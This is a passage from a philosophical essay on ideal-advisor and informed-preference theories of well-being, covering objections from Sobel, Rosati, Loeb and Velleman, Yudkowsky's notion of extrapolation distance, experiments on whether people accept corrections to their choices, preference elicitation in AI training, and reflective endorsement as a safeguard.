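The advisor might try living the lives one after another and remembering them all. Suppose informed Lena lives out a career as a musician, then goes back and retrains as an accountant at thirty. If the actual Lena retrained, she would never find out how her music would have gone. She might wonder about it for years or happily stop thinking about it. Informed Lena knows exactly what she gave up, so she cannot experience accountancy as Lena would. Living as an accountant first would only move the problem to her experience of music.

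Sobel considers forgetting as a solution. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, explains his model. The advisor lives one life and then forgets it completely, so that she begins the next without bias. After living them all, she regains every memory and compares the lives.

Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it. When informed Lena lived as an accountant, her first promotion may have delighted her. When she remembers it alongside forty years of concerts, she may find that delight faintly ridiculous, and it is not clear why her later judgement should count for more than her earlier one. He adds that the process might drive her mad. We could stipulate that the advisor stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to Lena to speak for her would go mad, in which case the sane advisor would be someone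 else.

Rosati raised a related difficulty about personality. Norlin explains it by contrasting the choice between liquorice and peach ice cream with the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change anyone's tastes, but each of these lives requires a person to cultivate some sensibilities and suppress others. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks this shows that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

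Several replies reject the claim that an advisor must live a life to judge it. In *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, Gwern reports that Anton Tupa thinks an advisor could assess a life perfectly from facts about it, without adopting its point of view. A comment under the LessWrong post, evidently by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, notes that experience can make judgement worse. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think it a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want anyone to treat that as a reason to give it to him now. He suggests using his present values to judge the experiences he might have, including getting what he would later want.

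The heroin example shows that someone who has lived a life may still judge it badly. Relying on a person's present values would also reduce alienation, because those values are her own. But she may then fail to appreciate a life that she would rightly come to love. Many people who are indifferent to children become devoted parents, and their earlier values seem a poor guide to how good parenthood would be for them.

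Another reply is that the ranking need not be perfect. Gwern notes that Sobel's objections lose much of their force if the advisor may make mistakes, and that Stephen Campbell defends a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. On the evidential reading, this seems enough, because we rely on imperfect evidence about everything else. But on the constitutive reading, the advisor's verdict is supposed to make one life better for a person than another, so it can't also be a slightly mistaken estimate of which is better. A constitutive theorist could say that some lives are incomparable. That may be true of music and accountancy, but then the advisor would have no answer for Lena.

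Even if an advisor could judge every life, her verdict might change over time. Informed Lena at thirty and informed Lena at sixty may disagree, and picking one seems arbitrary. The LessWrong post suggests simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. Because each member lives only one life, nobody has to forget anything, but nobody can compare all the lives either. The post defends the parliament as a way of estimating what someone values, not as a definition of it. One commenter worried that the members might vote for whatever would make the actual person more like themselves. Their decision could then have even less authority over Lena than the advice of a single informed self.

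Sobel's last worry is that an advisor who has experienced a far better existence might think her actual self better off dead. She might see her actual life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and judge it by how much she would lose rather than by how good it is. Yudkowsky attributes this to our tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains, and proposes removing that tendency from the idealised self. This would probably make her less gloomy. But Bleichrodt and colleagues removed loss aversion from their patient's answers too, and both cases raise the question of whether the launderer is correcting an error or changing what the person values.

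### Loeb on motives that are no longer hers

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, begins with changes of mind that nobody would dispute. He is thirsty, but he would not want to drink from the glass if he learned that it contained poison. He would be less keen to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard if he found out that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. One new fact changes his desire in each case, and the rest of his motives stay as they were. Full-information theories extend this improvement until the person knows everything, and Loeb thinks they cannot. His objection is roughly this:

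1. The informed counterpart's motives bear on the actual person's good because they are that person's own motives, improved by information.
2. A counterpart with full information would have so different a mind that her motives would no longer be the actual person's, improved.
3. So the counterpart's motives do not bear on the actual person's good.

Loeb's argument, unlike Rosati's, does not depend on whether the actual person would care about the advice. Even if Lena were in awe of her fully informed counterpart and eager to obey, Loeb could still ask why the desires of someone so unlike Lena should have anything to do with what is good for Lena.

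Gwern complains that Loeb and Sobel both treat the idealised agent too much like an ordinary human. Loeb worries, for instance, that learning enough would take lifetimes, but a sufficiently powerful mind could learn quickly and stay sane. This may well answer the doubt about whether full information is possible, but it strengthens Loeb's objection, because every additional power makes the counterpart less like the person. Sobel similarly said, in a passage Murphy quotes, that the limitations we idealise away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Lena loves an evening when the playing goes well partly because it often goes badly. A counterpart who could play anything perfectly at sight might find such evenings dull.

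A defender might answer that good advisors often differ greatly from the people they advise. A vet can know what is good for a dog without sharing any of its tastes. But the vet's desire for the dog to have an operation doesn't make the operation good for the dog. The comparison therefore supports the idea of an advisor who discovers what is good for someone, not one whose desires determine it.

### Velleman on how to present the facts

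An advisor might have all the facts and still have no settled preference, because her reaction could depend on how she pictures them. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, raised this problem for Brandt's method of vividly picturing the relevant facts:

1. The same fact can have many accurate representations.
2. Different representations can produce different desires in the same person.
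3. Nothing about the fact itself determines which representation she should use.
4. So there may be no single answer to what she would want if she knew the facts.

Lena can expect a small pension if she stays in music. She could read the monthly sum in a table, look at a photograph of the room it would rent, or spend an afternoon with a retired violinist who lives on that amount. If we asked for the most vivid representation, we would probably rule out the table. We still wouldn't know whether she should meet a violinist who jokes about being poor or one who cries about it, though both would give her a true picture of life on that pension.

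Even if we showed Lena all the facts, we would have to justify their order and mixture, because whatever she sees last may affect her most and one distressing photograph may outweigh everything else. A more promising reply, as with the choice of ideal conditions, is to count only the desires that every reasonable presentation of the facts would produce. If Lena's desire changes with the presentation, a careers adviser who reports it as her informed preference has probably chosen the presentation that produced it.

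### From full information to relevant information

All four arguments are strongest against theories that require a person to know everything. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments do not apply to a theory that requires the person to know only what they are capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept such a theory. Murphy similarly suggests that a theory with a more modest information condition might avoid both Sobel's and Rosati's objections.

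A theorist could make the condition more modest by counting only the information available at the time. Loeb, whom Gwern quotes, objects that what is good for a person would then depend implausibly on when she lived. For example, a man who took up smoking in 1920 could not have known what later research would show about lung cancer, so the modest condition would imply that smoking was not bad for him even if it killed him.

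It is better to limit the information to facts relevant to what the person already wants. Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink from a glass that, unknown to him, contains petrol. The fact that it is petrol matters because he wants gin, and it would matter just as much if nobody knew it. The smoker in 1920 presumably wanted to stay alive, so facts about lung cancer mattered for him too. But neither man needs to know what it is like to be a monk or a deep-sea diver. Each can learn the relevant fact without becoming a very different person, so Rosati's and Loeb's objections have little force here.

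This retreat answers the arguments where a person's aims are settled and she is mistaken about how to achieve them. It works less well when she is deciding what sort of person to become. Lena's choice plainly should take into account what twenty years of accountancy would feel like, but she may be unable to find out without living through them, and by then she may have different aims. A theorist who leaves this information out ignores some of what matters most in her decision.

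### Yudkowsky on distance

Information can change a person slightly or almost completely, so the question of whether her informed self speaks for her may not have a yes-or-no answer. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) treats the difference between the two selves as a matter of degree. The paper proposes that a future superintelligent AI should act on what humankind would want if, among other things, we knew more and thought faster. Such an AI would have to extrapolate people's wishes much further than any human adviser could, so Yudkowsky needed to say when extrapolation becomes risky.

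In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he wanted whichever box held the diamond. A Fred who knew where the diamond was would be so similar to the actual Fred that we just say Fred wants box B, and hardly notice that we have imagined a different Fred.

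Yudkowsky then asks what code Fred would want a superintelligent AI to have. This Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of AI. He would need years of education, would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and might come to reject many of his people's beliefs. He could end up wanting quite different code depending on how those years went. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of these future Freds.

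"Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, and how firm the steps were that led to it. Yudkowsky distinguishes three ranges:

- Short distance: the person would readily agree with the wish if someone explained it.
- Medium distance: she would need extended education and argument before it became obvious in retrospect.
- Long distance: she would find it blankly incomprehensible, and not merely outrageous or annoying.

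The diamond case is an example of short distance. For medium distance, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and sincerely says it is because Steve hurts people, though his real motive is hatred. But Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the killing from Fred's volition. Like Beaulieu, he includes a person's ideals about whom to become in what we idealise, and Fred's ideals connect him to the self who would reject the plan.

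How much an extrapolated wish counts should also depend on how distant it is from the person's present self. Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because we are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering in their lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky allows a superintelligent AI to go further, but wants distance to weaken positive instructions much faster than warnings. Suppose our unimaginably distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That may not be a reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have. Lena could likewise heed her informed self's warning against a ruinous contract, but want a much better explanation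 before retraining on that self's advice.

The idea of distance explains why informed preferences are so convincing in cases like Ron's and so doubtful in cases like Lena's. It also starts from the actual person, so a wiser adviser doesn't automatically have more authority. But Yudkowsky calls the measure ad hoc and expects something better to replace it. He gives it no units, and its two components can give conflicting results. A wish might be easy to explain but rest on guesswork, or it might follow from very firm steps that Fred could never understand. How hard something is to explain also depends on who is explaining it. A charming adviser could make accountancy seem much closer to Lena than a tedious one could, without changing either.

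The three ranges also leave out the clearest form of alienation, in which Lena can follow every step of her informed self's reasoning and still not want the life it recommends. The distance is not short, because she does not readily agree, and it is not long, because she understands the recommendation. It is not medium either if further argument would not persuade her. A scale based on explanation misses this case because it measures how well she could understand a preference, not whether she would accept it.

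Suppose instead that a long education would make accountancy seem obvious to Lena. Yudkowsky's scale would then put the wish at medium distance, but the education would have produced the Lena who found it obvious, so Rosati's question about authority applies to her too. It would help to know whether she still agreed after the lessons had stopped and she was back among her friends and instruments.

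## Endorsement inside and outside the elicitation setting

At the weekend workshop, Lena agreed that she would rather be an accountant, but by Tuesday she had disowned the preference. In the other cases of alienation, an adviser credited her with a preference she had never held. This time she held it and said so. The adviser gave her the information and asked her, as a careful launderer should, instead of guessing what an informed Lena would want.

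Asking people is better than guessing, but they give their answers in an unusual situation. An elicitation setting is any interview, experiment, workshop or dialogue that draws out people's preferences and may revise them. Lena had figures in front of her, no rehearsal to get to, and a helpful man waiting for her answer. Her agreement may have depended on any of these.

### Why agreement might not survive the journey home

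The most innocent explanation is that Lena forgot the figures. By Tuesday, she remembers that musicians earn little at fifty but not how little, and an invitation to play on Friday matters more to her than a vague worry about money. If this is what happened, her preference for accountancy should return when she sees the figures again, and her Saturday view deserves more weight because she knew more when she formed it.

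Lena may instead have deferred to the adviser. He was kind, he had given up his weekend, and he obviously hoped she would say yes. Brandt excluded the therapist's prestige from his procedure because of influences like this. Her deference could still be sincere, since she might feel quite convinced as long as someone with his training was there. In that case, her agreement on Saturday was mainly evidence of what she thought of him, and the figures alone would do little to convince her on Tuesday, though a phone call from him might do a lot.

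Some arguments persuade people only while they are listening. The adviser has made his case dozens of times and Lena is hearing it for the first time, so she can't think of an answer. On the train home she realises that his salary figures leave out everyone who trained as an accountant and then gave it up. She still remembers his whole case and now has an objection to it, so this time Lena is better informed on Tuesday than she was while listening to him.

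Her return to her ordinary roles and company is the hardest explanation to interpret. At the workshop she was a client surrounded by people making sensible plans, and at home she is back to being a musician with her friends. They may have shamed her out of a good decision, but playing with them may also have reminded her of something the adviser's charts left out. If she wants to be an accountant whenever she is among planners and stops wanting it whenever she plays music, it isn't obvious in which setting she better judges what is good for her.

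All of these explanations predict that Lena will agree on Saturday and disagree on Tuesday. Her change of mind alone therefore doesn't show either that the correction was wrong or that she has slipped back into error.

### Lapses and considered rejections

A person lapses if she drifts back to her old preference but would still accept, once reminded, the reasons that led her to give it up. Ahmed might learn that he can leave for his train at 6.30, then get up to leave at 6 the following week out of habit. When his wife points this out, he realises his mistake and sits down again. In a considered rejection, the person has the reasons in mind and understands them, but still rejects the corrected preference.

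The adviser can try to tell these apart by reminding Lena of the information, but if he invites her back to the same room and goes through the same charts, he brings back his own influence too. He would learn more by having someone else send her the figures on a plain sheet of paper, together with the best objections to his argument. If she then says "of course, I'd forgotten", she had probably lapsed. If she can explain his case accurately and say why it doesn't persuade her, she has probably rejected it.

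Her behaviour in the meantime is also evidence. Someone who sees her relapse as a lapse often tries to prevent the next one, as when a smoker asks his friends not to give him cigarettes. If Lena keeps enrolling on bookkeeping courses and missing them, she may well still want to retrain. That would be less likely if she cancelled the course and asked for her money back. Regret is less useful evidence, since Lena might regret the workshop on Tuesday and regret missing it when the rent is due.

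An adviser who counts every return to music as a lapse is projecting. But people do lapse, and a friend who treats whatever Lena says at home as her real view makes the opposite mistake. The adviser should apply the same standard to both days. If nobody checked on Saturday whether she understood the pension figures, he can't use her inability to recite them on Tuesday as a reason to dismiss what she says then.

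### Do people accept the correction?

Savage's change of mind over Allais's gambles is the classic example of someone who accepts a correction. He ignored the tickets that paid the same either way, following a rule called the sure-thing principle. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would change their minds as he did. They gave 29 people hypothetical gambles like Allais's. After choosing, each person read an argument for the opposite view of the principle and then chose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common pattern.

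With so few people and no money at stake, this was weak evidence. Experimenters at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test online with 147 people, who earned about €13 on average, partly based on their choices. At first, 60 of them broke the sure-thing principle. After reading the case for it, 32 of the 60 switched to complying. Of the 87 who had complied at first, 33 began to break the principle after reading the case against it. The number of people breaking it therefore went from 60 to 61.

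An adviser who presented only Savage's argument could truthfully report that more than half of those who made the "mistake" then corrected it. Another who presented only Allais's argument could report that more than a third of those who had complied with Savage's axiom recognised their error. So a person's acceptance of a correction straight after hearing the case for it is poor evidence that she was wrong before.

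However, the argument for the principle persuaded a significantly larger share of its readers than the argument against it, so people did not simply agree with whatever they read. Breaches of the principle also became less random. Afterwards, 50 people broke it in the way Allais had defended and only 11 in the opposite way, which nobody had defended. Some of the original choices seem to have been errors by the participants' own standards.

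*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports an experiment in which nobody argued for either side. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first considered general rules for choosing between gambles, illustrated with coloured circles. For each rule, a participant could let the experimenters apply it for her or make the relevant choice herself. She then made 33 choices between gambles, many of them ones where people tend to break the rules. Finally, the experimenters showed her every conflict between a rule she had selected and the gambles she had chosen. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave things as they were. Any of these decisions, original or revised, might determine her pay.

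Between 82% and 90% of participants selected each of the six standard rules. To check that people were not just agreeing with the experimenters, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, anyone who chooses *A* over *B* and *B* over *C* must choose *C* over *A*. Only about 11% selected these. The table gives the number of conflicts for each rule and what people did about them.

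| Rule | Conflicts | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: make the same choice each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose *p* from *p*, *q* and *r*, choose *p* from *p* and *q* | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: ignore a change in the part that two gambles share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
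| Independence: keep your choice when both gambles are mixed with the same third one | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: take the gamble with the better chance of beating any given sum | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people changed both the rule and the choices, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

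Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the participants' own standards, since people who resolved a conflict usually kept the rule. This is good evidence for rules like transitivity and consistency. The opposite rules also roughly measure deference, because hardly anyone could have a good reason to follow one, yet in 20% of those conflicts people changed their choices to fit the rule. Some of the 47% who changed their choices to fit the sensible rules may also have been deferring.

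The people who selected an absurd rule might have been unusually compliant or confused, so Nielsen and Rehbeck looked separately at participants who had selected both a rule and its opposite. The content of the rule also mattered to these participants, who changed their choices in 40% of conflicts with the standard rule but only 19% of conflicts with its opposite.

The dominance results suggest that a launderer shouldn't assume people who left a conflict alone had considered the correction and rejected it. Almost nobody, on reflection, wants a worse chance of winning more money, and 90% of participants selected the dominance rule. Yet they left nearly half of their conflicts with it unresolved. They may not have understood why their choices broke the rule, or they may have been tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last. That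 difference was not statistically significant, but in a version where they had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

Endorsing a rule also had little effect on what people did next. Participants who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This all happened within about an hour in the same laboratory. Someone can sincerely accept a principle in general terms and fail to act on it a few minutes later, before having had time to forget it.

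The online version of the experiment gives less support for treating revisions as endorsements. Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 500 people and concentrated on the independence rule, which 75% selected, while 25% selected its opposite. When their choices conflicted with the rule, people changed the choices 31% of the time and dropped the rule 24% of the time. When their choices conflicted with its opposite, the figures were 31% and 22%. Online participants were thus as willing to revise their choices to fit the wrong rule as the right one. Many of those who selected the opposite rule had probably misunderstood it, since people who did badly on comprehension questions were more likely to select it. But a launderer who saw only the revisions could not have told which people had understood the rule they selected.

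These participants also took a test of whether people stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the independence rule 36% of the time and dropped the rule 17% of the time. For those who scored above average, the figures were 27% and 30%, so the more reflective participants showed no tendency to side with the rule. People who sided with the rule made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 for those who dropped it. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that fast responses can indicate a strong preference, but we would also expect them from someone who lets the rule decide a question she finds difficult. One participant reported that the choices that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most".

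*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's findings with experiments in which people often kept choices that broke an axiom, and reports that critics think Nielsen and Rehbeck's method may overstate the axioms' appeal. The results may conflict less than they seem to. Branch independence is the rule closest to Savage's argument about the tickets, and Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants who broke it changed their choices in 55% of conflicts, though there were only 22 of these. In Osnabrück, a similar 53% changed their choices after reading the case for the sure-thing principle. The main difference is that the Osnabrück experimenters also challenged people whose choices had followed the principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not give people who had selected and followed a sensible rule any reason to reconsider it, so their participants had far more opportunities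 to move towards the standard rules than away from them.

A launderer can also influence whether a person accepts the result by how he divides up the problem. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed people which of their hypothetical choices were inconsistent with the axioms of expected utility theory and let them reconsider. They broke each axiom down until it was meant to be self-evident. The doctor with the cautious patient could use a procedure like this while the patient is well, which would be much better than correcting her answers with a formula. But a person can find each small step obvious and still object to the conclusion, so the doctor should also ask her whether she would want an operation that is more likely than not to kill her.

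### Does the change last?

The laboratory experiments cannot show whether a change of mind lasts, because participants revised their choices in the same session in which they first made them. The best-known evidence on longer periods comes from political deliberation. In 2019, the organisers of America in One Room brought together more than 500 randomly selected registered voters for a long weekend to discuss five major national issues. They also surveyed a control group who stayed at home. Fishkin and colleagues followed both groups for about a year and reported the results in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024).

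A year later, the people who had deliberated differed significantly from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted. This suggests that the effects of a workshop can last after people return to their families and jobs. The control group matters because there was a presidential election campaign during that year, and many voters could have changed their minds without attending a workshop.

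Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to political engagement, which the weekend stimulated. Greater engagement is different from lasting endorsement of particular conclusions. A participant might drop every opinion she formed at the event, yet follow the news more closely for a year and vote differently as a result. Similarly, the workshop might leave Lena with a permanent interest in her finances but no wish to be an accountant. If she still wanted to be one after a year, we would know that the preference had lasted, but not whether she now thought the workshop had been a fair way of reaching it.

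None of these studies measures whether people still accept the correction once they are back in their ordinary lives and have the reasons in front of them. Researchers could measure this fairly easily. Suppose 200 people accept a correction at a workshop. A month later, researchers ask 100 of them whether they still hold the corrected preference, and 50 do. They ask the other 100 the same question after sending them the original information and the strongest objections to it. If 90 of this second group still hold the preference, most of the people who reverted had forgotten the reasons, and their reversions were lapses. If only 52 do, forgetting explains very little of the reversion.

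The second result would not show whether people had deferred to the organiser or had since thought of better arguments. To find out, the researchers could have the organiser contact some people and a stranger with no stake in the answer contact the others, and ask everyone to explain what they now think of the original reasons. Having some people answer at home among friends and others alone in an office would help to measure the influence of company. They would also need a group who never attended the workshop, because some people's preferences change in a month anyway.

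### Correcting and eliciting preferences for AI training

These problems also arise when AI developers train language models on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that this method often assumes people have well-defined and consistent preferences and report them accurately apart from random noise. The paper cites research on kidney allocation in which people became indecisive when their answers had moral implications.

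A developer could try to correct for such effects. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind the corrected answers correspond to anything real, whether the correction might remove valuable information, and whether someone could abuse such corrections "to intentionally remove inconvenient feedback". They do not claim that any company has done this.

Paternalistic projection can happen without bad faith. Suppose many raters mark a chatbot down for being overfamiliar. The developer decides that they are only reacting to something new, and adjusts their scores to remove the effect. The adjusted ratings favour the chatbot as it is. The developer may be right that the dislike will wear off, but he could check by letting the raters use the chatbot for a month and asking them again. If he adjusts the scores without checking, the raters never learn that he has corrected them, so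 they have no chance to reject the result.

Dialogue is more open, because the person can see the proposed correction and argue with it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to help people work out what they want from an AI agent. A person names a value, such as respect, and comments on varied examples of the agent's behaviour. The model suggests which features she seems to be relying on and proposes others she might consider. She explains why these do or don't matter to her, and goes back through the examples if her idea of the value has changed.

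The system then asks her about the example it is least sure how to classify. If *p₁* is the probability that the model assigns to "respectful" and *p₀* the probability it assigns to "disrespectful", its uncertainty is:

*U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|*.

An example with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, while one with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an uncertainty of 0.1, so the system would ask about the first. Afterwards, a language model uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour on her behalf.

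In the first of two studies, 21 participants from the University of Waterloo judged whether an agent picking apples among other agents' orchards behaved respectfully. In the second, nine participants decided whom a driverless car should endanger in an unavoidable accident. After the dialogue, which took 16 to 18 minutes on average, each participant labelled 50 scenarios. The experimenters tested how well the system predicted the labels on scenarios it had not used, and compared it with a version that had people explain their judgements of examples but left out the reflective dialogue. The dialogue raised accuracy from 59% to 68% in the first study, where both kinds of label were weighted equally, and from 53% to 65% in the second. The second gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 27 points.

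Blair and colleagues take these gains as evidence that structured reflection helps people communicate their preferences. But in interviews, several participants in the first study said that the system's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. They labelled the scenarios after this revision. The system could therefore have predicted their labels better either because the dialogue drew out what they already thought, or because it gave them a new idea that their labels then reflected. Collecting labels both before and after the dialogue would help to separate these explanations.

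The influence isn't necessarily a fault. Few people have a settled view on what counts as respect between software agents in an orchard, and Blair and colleagues expect people to construct their preferences as they reflect. Participants could also refuse the suggestions, and at least one kept their original view. Being able to refuse protects people against projection better than silently adjusting their scores would. Still, the system chooses which features to suggest, and someone who has never thought about the question may readily adopt whatever it mentions.

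If someone forms a preference during the dialogue, there is no earlier preference to check it against, so it matters more whether she still accepts it later. Blair and colleagues report no check of later acceptance. Participants did the labelling right after the dialogue and then the interview, before they had gone back to their ordinary lives. A participant might decide a week later that the system had talked her into a silly definition of respect. Because the model judges by the stored conversation, it would keep applying that definition until somebody asked her again.

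## Reflective endorsement as a safeguard

An obvious safeguard is to require an adviser to ask the person again, and to count a corrected preference as hers only if she accepts it on reflection. This seems to deal with both objections. An adviser who had projected his own values onto Lena would find out when she disagreed, and nobody could credit her with a preference that meant nothing to her. How well the safeguard works depends on what she has to accept, and when.

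### Four choices in defining the requirement

Anyone who requires reflective endorsement has to settle four things:

- what the person endorses: the corrected preference, the procedure that produced it, or both;
- who endorses it: the actual person or the improved version of her;
- when she endorses it: before the correction or after it;
- whether she must actually endorse it, or whether it is enough that she would if someone asked.

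These options combine into 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions, some of which protect nobody. If the improved person, such as informed Lena, has to endorse the corrected preference, the requirement rules out almost nothing, because she already holds that preference.

The timing of Lena's endorsement matters. Before the correction, she can judge the procedure but does not yet know its result, so she would be agreeing to whatever it produced. Afterwards she knows both, but the correction may have changed the standards she judges by.

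Actual endorsement protects people best, but they can't always give it. The unconscious patient can't approve the doctor's formula, and a government that sets a pension default can't interview everyone. If it is enough that a person *would* endorse the correction, someone has to predict whether she would. A doctor who has projected her own attitude to risk onto the patient's preference can just as easily project it onto the patient's endorsement. When the person is conscious, a real opportunity to refuse is much better than a prediction. An employee who receives a clear letter and a one-page opt-out form has that opportunity, even if he never replies.

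### What Lena's endorsement rules out

Suppose the adviser tells Lena what he thinks she would want if she were informed, and how he worked it out. She can accept or reject his procedure and, separately, its result. The table gives the objection she could still raise in each case.

| | Lena endorses the result | Lena rejects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Lena endorses the procedure | Neither, unless the adviser produced her endorsement | Alienation |
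| Lena rejects the procedure | Projection | Projection and alienation |

Lena endorses the scrupulous adviser's procedure but rejects the result. She has no complaint about the facts he chose or how he weighed them, but accountancy still means nothing to her.

In the case of the careless adviser, she could endorse the result but reject the procedure. Ten years after retraining, happy in her job, she might learn that he had invented her informed preference because he valued pensions himself. She can be glad that she became an accountant and still object that he had no right to tell her it was what she would want.

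If she rejects both, he has little basis for calling the preference hers. His basis is strongest when she endorses both, provided she knows what he really did. If an adviser tried three sets of salary figures until one favoured accountancy, and showed her only that one, she has approved a procedure he didn't follow. Her rejection of a procedure doesn't prove projection, since she may have misunderstood a fair one.

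### Rosati's two-tier internalism

Connie Rosati worked out the most exact version of the requirement in "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996). As Hawkins explains it, the theory uses two sets of conditions. Ordinary optimal conditions are those in which most of us make judgements most of the time. They exclude being asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or in a state of intense emotion. Ideally authoritative conditions, *C*, improve a person's judgement about her own good until it can't go wrong. Two-tier internalism then holds that *y* is the best choice for *s* only if:

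1. under *C*, *s* would want her actual self to choose *y*, if she contemplated her actual self's situation as someone about to be in it; and
2. under ordinary optimal conditions, *s* cares about what she would want under *C*.

An informed Lena who recommends accountancy therefore has to imagine that she is about to live the actual Lena's life and do the job herself. This gives her a reason not to recommend a career that would make the actual Lena miserable.

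The second condition makes this an endorsement requirement. The actual Lena, when she is awake, sober and calm, has to care about what she would want under *C*. She need not recognise that accountancy is good for her, but if she discovered that she would want it under *C*, she would have at least some motivation to pursue it. The improved Lena thus endorses the result and the actual Lena endorses the conditions that produced it, though neither has to say so.

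Lena could meet this requirement the way people follow doctor's orders, out of respect for the source and not because anything about an accountant's life attracts her. Two-tier internalism is therefore a good answer to the complaint that her informed self has no authority over her, but a weaker one to the complaint that accountancy does not appeal to her.

Hawkins doubts that any conditions a real human being could occupy would reliably reveal what is good for that person. Her more damaging objection applies even if such conditions, *C*, exist. Everyone would also have to accept *C* as authoritative, but people disagree about when their own judgement is at its best. One of Hawkins's characters, Maud, is a religious ascetic who believes that pleasure comes from the devil. She might trust only what she would want after a long fast. If she doesn't care what she would want under *C*, two-tier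 internalism implies that nothing is good for her, which is hard to believe.

Sarch argues that every substantive theory of well-being conflicts with two-tier internalism. Hedonism illustrates the conflict. A hedonist believes that more pleasure would be good for Maud whatever she cares about. Under two-tier internalism, more pleasure can be good for her only if she cares what she would want under *C*, and nothing in hedonism guarantees that she does.

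Unlike Sarch, Hawkins would keep internalism for goods that a person already has. She describes Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure from writing, feels depressed and drained by it, and sees no value in it beyond the living it brings in. Hawkins cannot imagine anything that would convince her that writing is intrinsically good for Samia now. Slightly simplified, her own constraint is:

Something is basically good for a person at a given time only if, at that time, she responds positively to it, has an ongoing positive engagement with it, or is unaware of it but would respond positively if she were aware of it.

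The only imagined change is that the person notices something, so there is no fully informed self for her to disown. The constraint has the awkward consequence that if someone is too depressed to respond positively to anything, her family's love is not intrinsically good for her at that time. Hawkins accepts this, but points out that the family still has strong reasons to help her, because better futures are open to her.

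For future goods, Hawkins gives up the link with motivation altogether. Another of her characters, Martha, is an artist with recurrent depression. Medication would end the depression and make healthy relationships possible, but it would change her personality slightly and make her much less creative. Even if life on medication is the best life open to Martha, an accurate description of it may not motivate her at all, especially if she can't identify with the person she would become.

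This is a plausible account of welfare, but it gives Lena's adviser little guidance. Lena can't respond to life as an accountant until she is living it, so he would have to predict her response, and she would be the one harmed if he was wrong.

Rosati's requirement works better as a rule about what launderers may claim than as a theory of what is good for people. The rule does not need a single set of conditions that everyone accepts. The adviser can ask Lena which conditions she would trust, and say "you would prefer this" only on the basis of those. A hedonist who thinks that Maud is missing a great deal of pleasure could tell her so as his own opinion, but not as a claim about her informed preferences. The rule protects Maud from projection more than from her own mistakes, because it does not ensure that the conditions she trusts are good ones.

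### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Many officials already use a looser endorsement test. Thaler and Sunstein's standard for nudges, "better off, as judged by themselves", leaves open whether people judge before or after the nudge. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, Robert Sugden argued that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations. The first makes it meaningful to say that people want to make the choices they are nudged towards, but it covers far fewer cases than they have in mind. The second covers many cases but is no longer a rejection of paternalism. According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 2* (2019), an outline of the exchange, the first interpretation applies to people with self-control problems, which Sugden thinks are relatively rare.

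A dieter who asks the cafeteria to hide the cake wants the nudge in the narrow sense. Joe, who takes whatever is at the front of the counter, has not asked for one. If he finds fruit there, eats it and says afterwards that lunch was fine, he has judged himself well enough off, but he might have said the same if he had eaten cake.

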